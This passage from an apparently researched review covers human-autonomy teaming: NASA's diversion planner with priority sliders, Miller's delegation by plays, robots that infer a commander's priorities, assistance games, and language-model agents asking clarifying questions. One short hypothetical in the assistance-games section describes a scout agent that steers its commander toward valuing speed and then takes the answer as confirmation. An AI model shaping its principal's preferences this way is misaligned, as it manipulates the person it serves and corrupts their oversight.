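*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting ground station, where one operator follows up to 30 aircraft. When something goes wrong, the operator picks one of 13 "plays", such as "medical emergency". The play starts the planner with weights preset for that kind of event and brings up a checklist, with the operator's tasks in white and the software's in blue.

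The planner draws on weather reports, terrain, runway data, and the aircraft's position and condition. It rates airports on risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical facilities, then combines the ratings into a score. The operator sets each factor's weight with a slider. Weather has no slider and presumably affects the score mainly through the risk rating. A table below the sliders shows each recommended airport's value on each factor, in familiar units such as nautical miles where possible.

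In one example, the medical emergency play gave extra weight to medical facilities and arrival time. The planner ranked Cheyenne first because it had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther from the airport. An operator who cared more about landing quickly could raise the weight on distance or arrival time and run the query again. The operator could also try several settings and compare the results.

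Once the operator and the pilot agreed on an airport, the operator sent the route to the aircraft, and the pilot asked air traffic control for approval. The planner could not divert an aircraft by itself.

The sliders show which priorities the planner is using and let the operator correct them. Neither the soldier with the squad robot's icon nor the search drone's operator had such a control. Moving a slider is a simple use of the privileged loop in the dynamic SAT model. But the exchange is narrow, because the planner never prompts the operator about priorities and responds to new weights only with a new list of airports.

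### A small change that reverses the recommendation

Changing the weights can reverse the planner's choice, as with the ground robot and the drone at the bridge. The NASA papers do not give the planner's formula, so this illustration uses made-up scores and a weighted average of two factors.

| | Medical care | Weather | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.3 for medical care and 0.7 for weather |
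|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Airport B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The planner recommends airport A with equal weights and airport B with the other weights. The two airports tie when medical care has a weight of about 0.44. Equal weights are close to that point, so a small movement of the slider would reverse the recommendation. An operator can't see this from the ranking alone. If the display marked the weight at which the airports tie, the operator would know whether the exact weights mattered.

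### Results with and without the teaming features

Brandt and colleagues tested the ground station with four dispatchers and two airline pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the new teaming features and one without, in varying order. Researchers playing the flight crews reported problems such as a critically ill passenger or an open cargo door. Each scenario called for about six diversions.

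Strybel, Keeler and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, analysed how the same six people behaved. The table combines timings from this analysis with the ratings Brandt and colleagues collected.

| Measure | With teaming features | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the diversions they chose (1 to 9) | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
| Acceptability of the planner's recommendations (1 to 9) | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
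| Willingness to rely on a recommendation without hesitation (1 to 9) | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Time per change of flight plan | 101.2 s | 63.7 s | .026 |
| Time spent looking at the planner per change | 53.6 s | 27.5 s | .009 |

Participants also reported a lower workload with the features, on a five-point scale completed at intervals during the task. All six preferred the station with the features, and they rated the weights 8.33 out of 9 on average for usefulness in choosing an airport. However, they were reluctant to let the planner decide for them, and their ratings of reliance, the closest measure of trust, hardly differed between the two versions.

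Each change of flight plan took 37.5 seconds longer with the features. Participants looked at the planner for about 26 seconds longer and at the traffic map for 17 seconds longer, but spent six seconds less on other displays such as charts and flight instruments. Even when they left the sliders alone, they looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, so they probably spent part of the extra time reading the table. Strybel and colleagues asked whether the extra time led to better diversions but did not measure this. A delay of half a minute could matter with a fire on board, but would matter much less if the weather were worsening at a destination an hour away.

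The record of who moved the sliders is more informative than the ratings. When a fire broke out in a lavatory, five of the six participants changed the weight on distance, presumably because they wanted the aircraft to land sooner. Two made changes when the weather was bad at the destination, one for a fire in the wheel well, and one for the medical emergency. All these changes were to distance or arrival time. In the lavatory fire, most operators apparently noticed that the preset priorities did not match what they wanted and corrected them. So people will tell software their priorities, at least when they have just learned how and doing so changes the result.

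### Why the effect of the sliders remains unknown

The researchers added several features at once. Both versions of the station had plays and ranked recommendations, but only the version with teaming features had the table of factors, the visible and adjustable weights, and the electronic checklist, which replaced a paper one. Brandt and colleagues say a window on the map gave reasons for the recommended airport in both versions, but Strybel and colleagues list those reasons only for the version with teaming features.

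The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of two-way exchange. Participants may have felt more confident because they could change the weights, because they could see the planner's reasons, or because the checklist was easier to use. One participant valued the display for both showing "why" and letting them control the weights. A third version, in which operators could see the weights but not change them, would help separate these explanations. Researchers would also need to judge the quality of each diversion independently, since people can feel confident about a poor choice.

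In a later experiment, twelve airline pilots used the tools on a tablet in the cockpit of a flight simulator. Each flew three emergency scenarios with the teaming features and three without. Battiste and colleagues report no differences in situation awareness, workload or trust, although the pilots clearly preferred having the features. The pilots also said the tools reduced their workload, but their ratings after each flight did not show this.

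Five of the 12 pilots never moved a slider, and two more moved one in only one scenario. For those five, communication about priorities went only from the agent to the pilot, although the tablet allowed both directions. They had little training with the tools, and some may have been satisfied with the preset weights. Pilots also asked for better labels on the sliders, which suggests that they were unsure what a given position meant. A dispatcher may know that medical care matters more than fuel but not how far apart to set the two sliders.

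### What weights cannot express

Suppose a third airport, C, has the best hospital in the region but fog has closed its runway, so it scores 1.0 on medical care and 0 on weather. If an operator worried about a patient gives medical care a weight of 0.9, C scores 0.90 and A scores 0.86, so the planner recommends an airport where the aircraft cannot land. The operator needs a hard limit that excludes C regardless of the weights. A real planner would probably reject a closed runway automatically, but an operator may know of limits its designers did not foresee.

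Weights are also a poor way to correct a fact. If the operator learns that the hospital near A is full, lowering the weight on medical care will move A down the list, but it will also make medical care count for less at every other airport. Suppose a fourth airport, D, scores 0.8 on medical care and 0.55 on weather. Lowering the weight on medical care to 0.3 puts B first, with 0.75. If the operator could instead cut A's medical score to 0.2 and keep the weights equal, D would come first, with 0.675 against B's 0.65. The right correction depends on the operator's reason for the change, which a slider gives the operator no way to enter.

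Exceptions cause a similar problem. An operator might want the nearest trauma centre unless a doctor on board decides the patient can wait. With sliders, the operator has to remember to change the weights when the doctor reports. Shively and colleagues propose "working agreements" that can include such conditions. For example, software might follow a route by itself until it detects a possible hazard, then check with the operator before continuing.

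Christopher Miller, a researcher at the US company Smart Information Flow Technologies, treats priorities as one of five kinds of instruction. The table summarises his scheme from *Delegation Architectures* (2005), with examples for a flight carrying a sick passenger.

| What the supervisor provides | Example | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Get the passenger to a trauma centre | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
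| A plan | Fly to Cheyenne by this route | Follow it if possible, or report that it cannot |
| Something to avoid | Do not cross the storm | Avoid it if possible, or report that it cannot |
| Something to include | Alert the hospital before landing | Do it if possible, or report that it cannot |
| Priorities | Medical care matters more than fuel | Find the option with the most value by that standard |

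An agent may find the first four kinds of instruction impossible to carry out, and must then report the problem. Priorities never trigger such a report, because one option always scores highest even if all of them are bad. Their advantage is that they cover a wide range of situations, and Miller recommends them for supervisors who must give instructions well in advance, for circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. An operator could also combine the kinds, for example by excluding C outright and using weights to choose among the rest.

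An agent could also learn how to weight its priorities from its supervisor's choices, as robots do in a later scout game, but it would still need a way to receive limits, reasons and exceptions.

### Delegating by plays

NASA's plays come from work by Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, who modelled delegation to machines on a sports team's playbook. In *Trust and Delegation* (2014), Miller describes a play as a short name for a goal and a partly restricted set of methods for reaching it. His example is the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can choose their own paths, but a running play would not count as a Hail Mary even if it gained the same ground. The captain can call the play by name alone or add instructions, such as which players should run where.

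The shared vocabulary saves time because the user doesn't have to spell out what each named mission includes. Miller's 2005 paper describes a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. A user who selects "airfield denial" must also provide a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software represents such a mission as flying in, attacking and leaving, and it can work out the remaining details. It can produce a workable plan for several aircraft from as few as five selections. A user who wants more control can specify, for example, whether the aircraft fly in formation. If the target is too far away for the fuel available, the software reports that it cannot make a plan.

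*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested a simpler playbook in a game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots using plays, manual control or both, and the researchers concluded that the delegation interface improved performance.

The plays in NASA's ground station used part of this idea, because each one only set the weights and opened a checklist. Brandt and colleagues planned to add branches and different levels of automation. IMPACT was another system in which operators set constraints.

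A play also depends on unstated rules. Miller points out that football rule books don't need to forbid guns on the field, because players already share society's rules. He calls these background assumptions a "backplane". Software has only the assumptions its designers built in, such as an alert when an aircraft has just enough fuel left to get home. A dispatcher who calls for the "medical emergency" play may therefore assume limits that the planner does not have. Miller recommends that software check a play against such background rules and report any conflict before carrying it out.

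### Agreeing before the task and reviewing it afterwards

In *Delegation and transparency* (2014), Miller argues that automation cannot save people effort if they have to keep track of everything it does and why. Delegation should determine what the person and the agent communicate. If they have agreed on a goal and an acceptable range of methods, the agent can work within that range without explaining each step. It needs to report progress occasionally and to interrupt when something departs from the agreement. Miller compares this to an anaesthetist who supervises several subordinates, reviews their plans at the start, and expects an interruption only if a case departs from its plan.

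Miller later extended the argument to the whole cycle of work. In *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) adopt his point that explanations during a task draw attention away from the task, and that an agent may have to act before a person can read its explanation. They propose initial training followed by a cycle of briefing, task and review. The review corrects misunderstandings, so the next briefing can be shorter and the next task needs fewer explanations.

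Barber and colleagues use the example of an Air Force system for defending against small drones, which ranks possible responses using weighted scores. Under some conditions it can act without asking, which confuses operators who don't know them. A briefing could explain the conditions when there is time to discuss them. The researchers had a design and a plan for an experiment, but no results showing that the cycle reduces communication or improves performance.

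The earlier experiments provide some indirect support. In Lakhmani's cordon task, questions from the robot made participants miss events, and Lakhmani suggested asking before the search began. NASA's preset weights save the operator from setting six sliders during an emergency. But the lavatory fire shows that advance settings can be wrong even for an event the designers anticipated. A review afterwards could have led the designers to change the preset weight on distance, so that the next operator would not have to correct it during a flight.

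A goal that changes midway is a harder test of Miller's argument. Suppose a flight is diverting to Cheyenne because a passenger seems to be having a heart attack. A doctor on board then finds that the problem is minor, and the captain now prefers an airport where the other passengers can catch connecting flights. The aircraft is on course, and its fuel and the weather are as predicted. An agent that reports only deviations from the agreed plan will report nothing and keep working toward the old goal until someone tells it the new one.

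Advance agreement can still make the change quicker to communicate. If the operator and the agent already have a play for a non-urgent diversion, the operator can call it and replace all the weights at once. If no play fits, they need a longer exchange during the task, which Miller's approach was meant to avoid. A review after landing could add a play for similar cases on later flights.

When conditions or goals change, airline crews pause to brief each other again, and Shively and colleagues suggest that people and software do the same. Either side could call for the new briefing. The software might do so when the operator's actions stop matching the recorded goal, such as when the operator starts comparing airports by their connecting flights instead of their hospitals. With that addition, Miller's argument works reasonably well for changes that leave time for a pause. If the change is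 sudden and unanticipated, the operator still has to explain the new goal while handling the emergency.

### Building and repairing understanding over a system's life

Holder and colleagues' 2021 proposal looks beyond a single mission to cover six stages: conceptual design, detailed design, sales, training, daily use and updates. It draws on practitioners' experience and includes no experiment of its own.

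Designers should first list what the agent and the people using it need to know from each other. Later, they can decide how far users may "tune" the agent. In one computer-vision project, the options included a dial for trading missed targets against false alarms, with an explanation of what each setting was good for. The dial would resemble NASA's sliders, but the user could choose a setting in advance for a whole type of work.

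People can misunderstand a system before they use it. Sales demonstrations often create unrealistic expectations, and trainers tend to use data on which the system performs especially well. Holder and colleagues recommend training people with data from their own workplace and letting them see the system fail. Otherwise, people tend to judge an agent by human standards and may lose confidence in it when it makes a mistake no human would make, such as labelling a flagpole as a person.

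Once the system is in use, performance reviews and logs can capture what an operator knew that the agent did not. In the full-hospital case, the record should include why the operator rejected airport A as well as the choice itself. Developers could then add a way to enter hospital capacity, instead of concluding that dispatchers care less about medical care.

Updates can undo an established agreement between operator and agent. If a new version of the planner changed the preset weights for a medical emergency, a dispatcher who called the same play would be giving a different instruction, perhaps without knowing it. Holder and colleagues want developers to explain how each update affects how people and agents work together. They also ask whether users can run the old and new versions side by side, and return to the old one if the new one is worse.

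## The scout game, in which robots infer the commander's priorities

NASA's operators told the flight planner their priorities by moving sliders, but an agent can also try to infer a person's priorities from their choices. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a computer game in which robot scouts propose routes and a human commander accepts or rejects them. It also tested whether the commander could tell what the scouts had inferred.

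### What the commander knows and the scouts don't

Three scouts start in one corner of a 20-by-20-tile map and must find a safe path to the opposite corner. A tile may contain a bomb or another device, which stays hidden until a scout comes close. On the way, the scouts also try to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect gold. These four goals compete, since a detour to pick up gold takes time.

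Only the commander knows how much each goal matters, expressed as four percentages that add up to 100. Each participant received one of seven sets of percentages at random and kept it for the whole game. Four of the sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except gold. Because the researchers assigned the priorities, they could compare the scouts' estimates with a correct answer. The robots in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* learned people's own values, for which there is no known correct answer.

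In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the commander accepted or rejected it. If the commander rejected a route, the scout made a new plan from the updated estimate and carried it out without asking again. Yuan and colleagues set this limit because a commander who could keep rejecting proposals until the right one came up would in effect be operating the scouts by remote control.

The scouts always proposed the plan they currently rated best, although they might have learned more by proposing one they were unsure about. Yuan and colleagues worried that uncertain proposals would make the scouts look unreliable and mislead the commander about what they had inferred. If all three routes ignored the suspicious devices, a commander who cared about bombs could see that the scouts had misjudged what mattered.

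The researchers varied how much the scouts explained. One group saw only the proposed routes with a plain description. A second group also saw a brief explanation of each route's main advantage, for example that it was among the top 1 per cent for saving time. The third group saw a full explanation, which also described what exploration or gold would be lost by taking the route and how the scouts' estimate of the commander's priorities had changed.

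### The mathematics of inferring priorities

Suppose that a plan's value to a person is

U = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where φ (phi) scores the plan on each goal and w holds the person's hidden weights. People don't always choose the plan with the higher value, so the method gives each choice a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U_A − U_B)))

Here β (beta) measures how consistently the person picks the better plan. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never choose the worse plan. Researchers call this model of choice Boltzmann rationality.

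The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the weights. It multiplies its belief in each possible set of weights by the probability of the observed choice under that set, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In this example with made-up numbers, the robot assigns equal probability to two pairs of weights for speed and safety, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and β is 5. Plan A scores 0.9 on speed and 0.3 on safety, and plan B scores 0.4 on speed and 0.9 on safety. The person picks plan B.

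| Possible weights | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of picking B | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed first (0.8, 0.2) | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Safety first (0.2, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The belief in "speed first" is now about 0.19, from (0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.87). If the person picks B again from the same two plans, the belief falls to about 0.05.

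A choice is informative only if different weights would favour different plans. If one plan scores 0.9 on both goals and the other 0.4 on both, the first is better by 0.5 under either set of weights, so the person's choice leaves the robot's belief at 0.50.

The scouts use the same kind of choice rule, but they keep a single estimate of the four weights rather than applying Bayes' rule in full. Each weight starts at 25 per cent. After every round, the scouts shift the estimate in the direction that makes the commander's answers more probable. If the commander accepts a route toward a suspicious device, for example, the weight on investigating devices goes up and the others go down.

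The scouts then adjust their estimate again, assuming that the commander is trying to teach them. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight combinations, and a helpful commander would pick the one that moves the scouts' estimate closest to the commander's actual priorities. The scouts therefore also learn from the combinations the commander didn't pick. People interpret each other similarly. For example, someone who asks for warm coffee probably doesn't want it hot, because otherwise they would have asked for hot coffee.

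### What the explanations changed

After every second round, the researchers asked participants to set four sliders to show how much importance they thought the scouts currently gave each goal. This measured how well participants understood the scouts. The scouts did not use the answers.

The researchers compared rankings of the goals using Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The analysis covered 135 psychology students, 45 in each group.

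| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the scouts' estimate and the real priorities (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Did participants' understanding of the scouts improve during the game? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average playing time | 20.8 min | 22.5 min | 32.3 min |

The scouts learned something in every group, but they learned more when they explained their proposals (p < .001). They used the same learning method throughout, so the difference must have come from the participants' answers. This is direct evidence, which the scripted cordon experiments could not provide, that an agent's disclosure can improve what it learns from a person.

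Full explanations took about ten minutes longer than brief ones and gave participants a better understanding of the scouts, but they did not help the scouts learn significantly more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have had no attention left for the extra detail, or may have been unable to use it with only eight possible answers. Another possibility is that commanders could answer well without knowing what the scouts believed, as long as they knew which goals each route served, which was already in the brief explanations.

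The scouts' estimates levelled off after roughly four of about 16 rounds. A τ of 0.5 means that they had about three quarters of the pairs of goals in the right order, and later answers did not correct the rest. Even a perfect ranking would not guarantee good plans, because τ does not measure the sizes of the weights. In the airport example, a small change in the weights reversed the recommendation.

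Yuan and colleagues left the effect on team performance for later work. They also excluded 13 participants, seven of them from the full-explanation group, because their alignment scores were outliers. Excluding people based on the outcome being measured can make a group look more consistent than it was.

Trust did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, 2024) found in a simulation that shared values mattered for trust when the task was risky.

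The experiment also had no group that told the scouts its priorities directly. Participants could see the correct percentages on the screen and already had four sliders for describing the scouts' beliefs. Similar sliders for instructing the scouts could have given them the exact weights before their first move. Yuan and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that people's needs are too varied to program in advance and hard to translate into a form a machine can use. That may well be true outside the game, but the experiment didn't test whether inference works better than asking people to state their priorities.

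### Why people gain by acting informatively

The idea that a person would teach a robot through their choices comes from assistance games, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined mathematically. In these games, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and learns from what the human does. It tries to maximise the human's reward without adopting the human's desires as its own. For example, a robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should help them get it, but should not want coffee itself.

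Earlier methods for learning goals from behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning, assumed that the person acts as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is not always the person's best strategy. In their example, a person makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that they prefer staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51.

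In simulated navigation tasks with 500 different reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that only pursued the reward. No real people took part. The human's preferences stay fixed in the model, which does not explain how a person and a robot would come to interpret each other's actions the same way.

Assistance games are computationally hard to solve because the robot must plan for everything it might learn. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found an exponentially faster way to solve them exactly. Their method also allows for humans who don't always act rationally.

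*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows what can go wrong if a robot ignores the possibility of teaching. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes. The next block must go at the side for shape 1, but it can go at the side or on top for shape 2. The person wants shape 1, but the robot gives that only a 20 per cent chance.

A robot that takes the person's moves literally assumes that someone building shape 1 would always put a block at the side, and that someone building shape 2 would do so half the time. If the person puts a block there, the robot's belief in shape 1 rises to only 33 per cent, so it completes shape 2. A block on top would make shape 1 seem even less likely. If the robot's initial belief in shape 1 is below one third, no move by the person can stop it from building the wrong shape.

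A robot that expects to be taught would reason that someone who wanted shape 2 would have put the block on top, because that fits only shape 2. It therefore takes the block at the side as a clear request for shape 1. Other researchers have objected that the person may not be teaching. Lazarski and Fisac reply that this kind of robot gives people more control either way, because it responds more strongly to what they do. But it may respond more strongly to moves that meant nothing, too. The person could avoid this problem by using the privileged loop of the dynamic SAT model to tell the robot which shape to build.

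### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft test

Early assistance games usually had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to building houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The player sees a transparent blueprint of the house, and the assistant has to infer the design from what the player builds.

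AssistanceZero is a learning program based on AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The program uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, then picks a promising one. PPO, an established learning method, barely helped in the same task, probably because it had to learn to predict the goal while also learning to act on it, and its rewards were very noisy.

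Sixteen people tested the assistant. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a real human expert who could not see the blueprint. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

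Participants were impressed by how the agent learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest, so one correction could save the player many actions. However, mistakes in Minecraft are easy to undo, and the blueprint never changed during a build.

### Priorities that change midway

A robot that assumes fixed priorities becomes harder to correct the longer it has been right. Suppose the person in the earlier example picks B ten times, then learns something that makes speed more important and starts picking A. The table compares a robot that assumes fixed weights with one that assumes a 10 per cent chance that the weights swap before each choice.

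| | Assumes fixed weights | Allows for a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in "speed first" after ten choices of B | Less than one in a million | 3% |
| Belief after the next choice, of A | About two in a million | 47% |
| Choices of A needed to pass 50% | 9 | 2 |

The robot that allows for a swap adapts much faster, but it can't tell a change of mind from a mistake after one choice. A single slip by a person who still wants safety would also raise its belief in "speed first" to 47 per cent.

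*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn from recent experience, also notes that behaviour which was ideal before a change of reward can be misleading afterwards. One remedy is to give recent choices more weight, as in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024). In a simulated test with changing preferences, this method did better than one that weighted all choices equally.

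If the commander's priorities changed, the scouts would probably adapt faster than the robot that assumes fixed weights, since they adjust a single estimate and don't build up certainty. The game did not test this because the priorities never changed.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, allow the human's preferences to differ in every round. They prove that, over many rounds, a human and an assistant can learn to get at least about 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have got. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. But the human here sees the new preference and acts on it before the assistant moves, so the assistant gets a fresh signal each round. An agent working alone gets no such signal when its supervisor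 changes their mind.

The guarantee also requires that the preferences don't depend on earlier rounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when they do. Such dependence is plausible because an AI system can influence what people want, a problem that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses. A scout that kept emphasising how fast its routes were might persuade a commander to care more about speed, then treat the commander's next answer as proof that it had been right.

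### Mistaken and hurried choices

The value of β determines how much a robot learns from one choice. If the person who picked B was in a hurry, their true β might be 1 instead of 5. The choice should then lower the belief in "speed first" only from 0.50 to 0.42, but a robot that still assumes a β of 5 lowers it to 0.19. In Wright and colleagues' cordon experiment, wrong answers tended to come faster than right ones. A robot could therefore give quick answers less weight, although an experienced supervisor may be both quick and right.

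Yuan and colleagues excluded 19 participants who failed attention checks during the game. The results therefore apply to commanders who were paying attention, and busy supervisors may be less attentive.

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, but systematic ones don't. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one farther away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one, or better, and seeing the mistake again will strengthen this conclusion. In the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged inference much more than the irrationality itself. People who are still learning a task pose a related problem, because their early choices may reflect inexperience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning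 Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that some methods can infer such a person's preferences reliably and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that the model of the human also matters when training an assistant. Their simulated rational players finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with the rational players performed worst across a range of simulated partners. The best assistants were trained with simulated players that combined planning with imitation of real people, learned from recordings of only five people.

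*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that small errors in a model of human behavior can in principle lead to disastrous conclusions about what a person wants. Under certain conditions, though, the errors in the inference stay small, and improving the model steadily improves the inference.

### Goals missing from the model

The example robot considers only speed and safety. Suppose the person mainly wants speed but also wants the scouts to stay out of sight, and plan A crosses open ground. The person picks plan B every time, so the robot becomes nearly certain that they put safety first. When it later chooses between two hidden routes, it takes the slow one. More choices of the same kind would only make it more confident in its mistaken conclusion.

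The scouts could make a similar mistake about any concern outside their four goals. Even AssistanceZero's enormous range of goals includes only arrangements of blocks. It can't represent a player's wish to build the roof themselves, because its reward depends only on how closely the house matches the blueprint.

Private facts, such as the full hospital in the airport example, can cause the same confusion.

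Sometimes the robot could detect that its model is missing a goal. If the person picks A whenever both routes are hidden but B whenever A is exposed, neither set of weights predicts their choices well. The robot could then report that it can't explain the choices and ask what it has overlooked. The person would have to name the missing goal rather than answer yes or no, and the robot would need some way to add it to its model.

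### When an agent should ask

The same mathematics can help an agent decide whether to interrupt a person with a question. When both sets of weights are equally likely, plan B is the robot's best option, with an expected value of 0.65. If the robot first learned the person's true weights, it could choose the right plan in either case, and the expected value would rise to 0.79. A reliable answer therefore adds 0.14. After the person has picked B once, an answer adds only about 0.05. If an interruption reduces the value by 0.10, the robot should ask before the person picks B but not afterward.

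In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into AI assistants that work from written requests. In simulated cooking tasks, their system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the new system asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards. The users were also simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name tests with real people as an important next step.

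Inference can replace an explicit statement of priorities when the person makes frequent, careful choices based on them, the priorities are stable, and a wrong guess is easy to correct. It is especially useful for trade-offs that people find hard to put into numbers. Some help requires little knowledge of the person's goal. For example, the assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) writes only the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the person.

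Hard limits are difficult to infer from a commander's choices. If a commander has always rejected routes through a minefield, the scouts can't tell whether such routes are forbidden or only strongly disfavored, and an urgent mission might lead them to try one. A supervisor should state such a limit before the task starts, because the first mistake may be fatal.

A sudden change of intent poses a different problem, because the robot may have little reason to ask about it. After ten choices of B, the robot that assumes fixed weights assigns almost no value to asking about them, even if the person has just changed their mind. The robot that allows for a swap would ask after the first surprising choice of A, when it estimates the value of an answer at about 0.13, but it too would have little reason to ask before that choice. The operator who has just heard where the hikers were heading may not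 have any choices to make for several minutes, so she has to tell the drone about the river herself.

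## Language-model agents and how users state their intent to them

The search operator could tell her drone about the river in one sentence if the drone understood ordinary language. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggested a chat box in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, but it needed either an agent that understood ordinary language or a trained user. Agents built on large language models now interpret ordinary language well. They can work for hours on a request made in plain words, writing software or searching the web.

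The harder problem now is that users leave things out of their instructions. NASA's flight planner had a slider for each priority, which reminded operators that fuel and medical care might conflict, whereas a user typing into an empty text box gets no such reminder.

### What a short request leaves out

Suppose the manager of an online shop writes to a coding agent, "Make the monthly order export faster." The export is a file of the month's orders, which an accountant loads into another program. The manager knows far more than the request contains. The table sorts some of this knowledge by the three kinds of information in the dynamic SAT model.

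| Kind of information | What the manager could tell the agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | The accountant needs the file by nine o'clock on the first of the month. |
| Constraints and priorities | The columns must stay in the same order, because the accountant's program depends on it. Speed matters more than including the last hour's orders. |
| Expected outcome | Exporting 50,000 orders takes less than a minute, and the totals stay the same. |

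The agent can find out some of this itself, for example by timing the export or reading the column order in the code. But the code doesn't show that someone else's program depends on that order, or that the manager would accept data an hour old. Developers have tried to get such information to agents through clarifying questions, plans the user can edit, and written instructions the agent reads at the start of every task.

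### Questions before the work starts

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much it helps language models to ask the user questions. They took 500 real reports of problems in Python software, each with tests that show whether a repair works. The language model GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary that left out the important details. Six models then tried to fix the problems under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus an instruction to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user and answered from the full report.

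All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions than when they had only the summary, by up to 74 per cent. They solved significantly more again with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to its full-report success rate, reaching 89 per cent of it by asking questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80 per cent of theirs, Deepseek-v2 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 per cent.

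These percentages overstate the effect of the questions, because agents could solve some problems from the summary alone. For example, an agent that solves 50 problems with full reports, 30 with summaries and 40 with questions reaches 80 per cent of its full-report performance, but the questions close only half of the gap between summaries and full reports. The older models' absolute rates were also modest. With questions, Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6 per cent of the problems and Haiku 26.8 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about Sonnet 4, giving 41.8 per cent in one place and a breakdown that implies about 62 per cent in another.

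Some agents asked which files they needed to change. Most had a higher success rate on the problems where they got this information, but Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse (52 per cent with it, 55 without). The agents chose when to ask, so the problems where they asked may have been harder or easier than the rest. Qwen often received the file's location and then searched the code for it anyway, which shows that an agent can obtain an answer and not use it.

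The summaries were also vaguer than most real requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with naturally incomplete reports, which tended to include more error messages, code and steps for reproducing the problem. An ordinary user's agent may therefore gain less from asking questions than the agents in the experiment did.

### Knowing when to ask

The agents almost never asked questions unless ordered to. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either a full report or a summary and let it decide whether to ask. They tried three wordings of the invitation to ask questions, from neutral to strongly encouraging. The table gives each model's result with its best wording. An agent that guessed would be right half the time.

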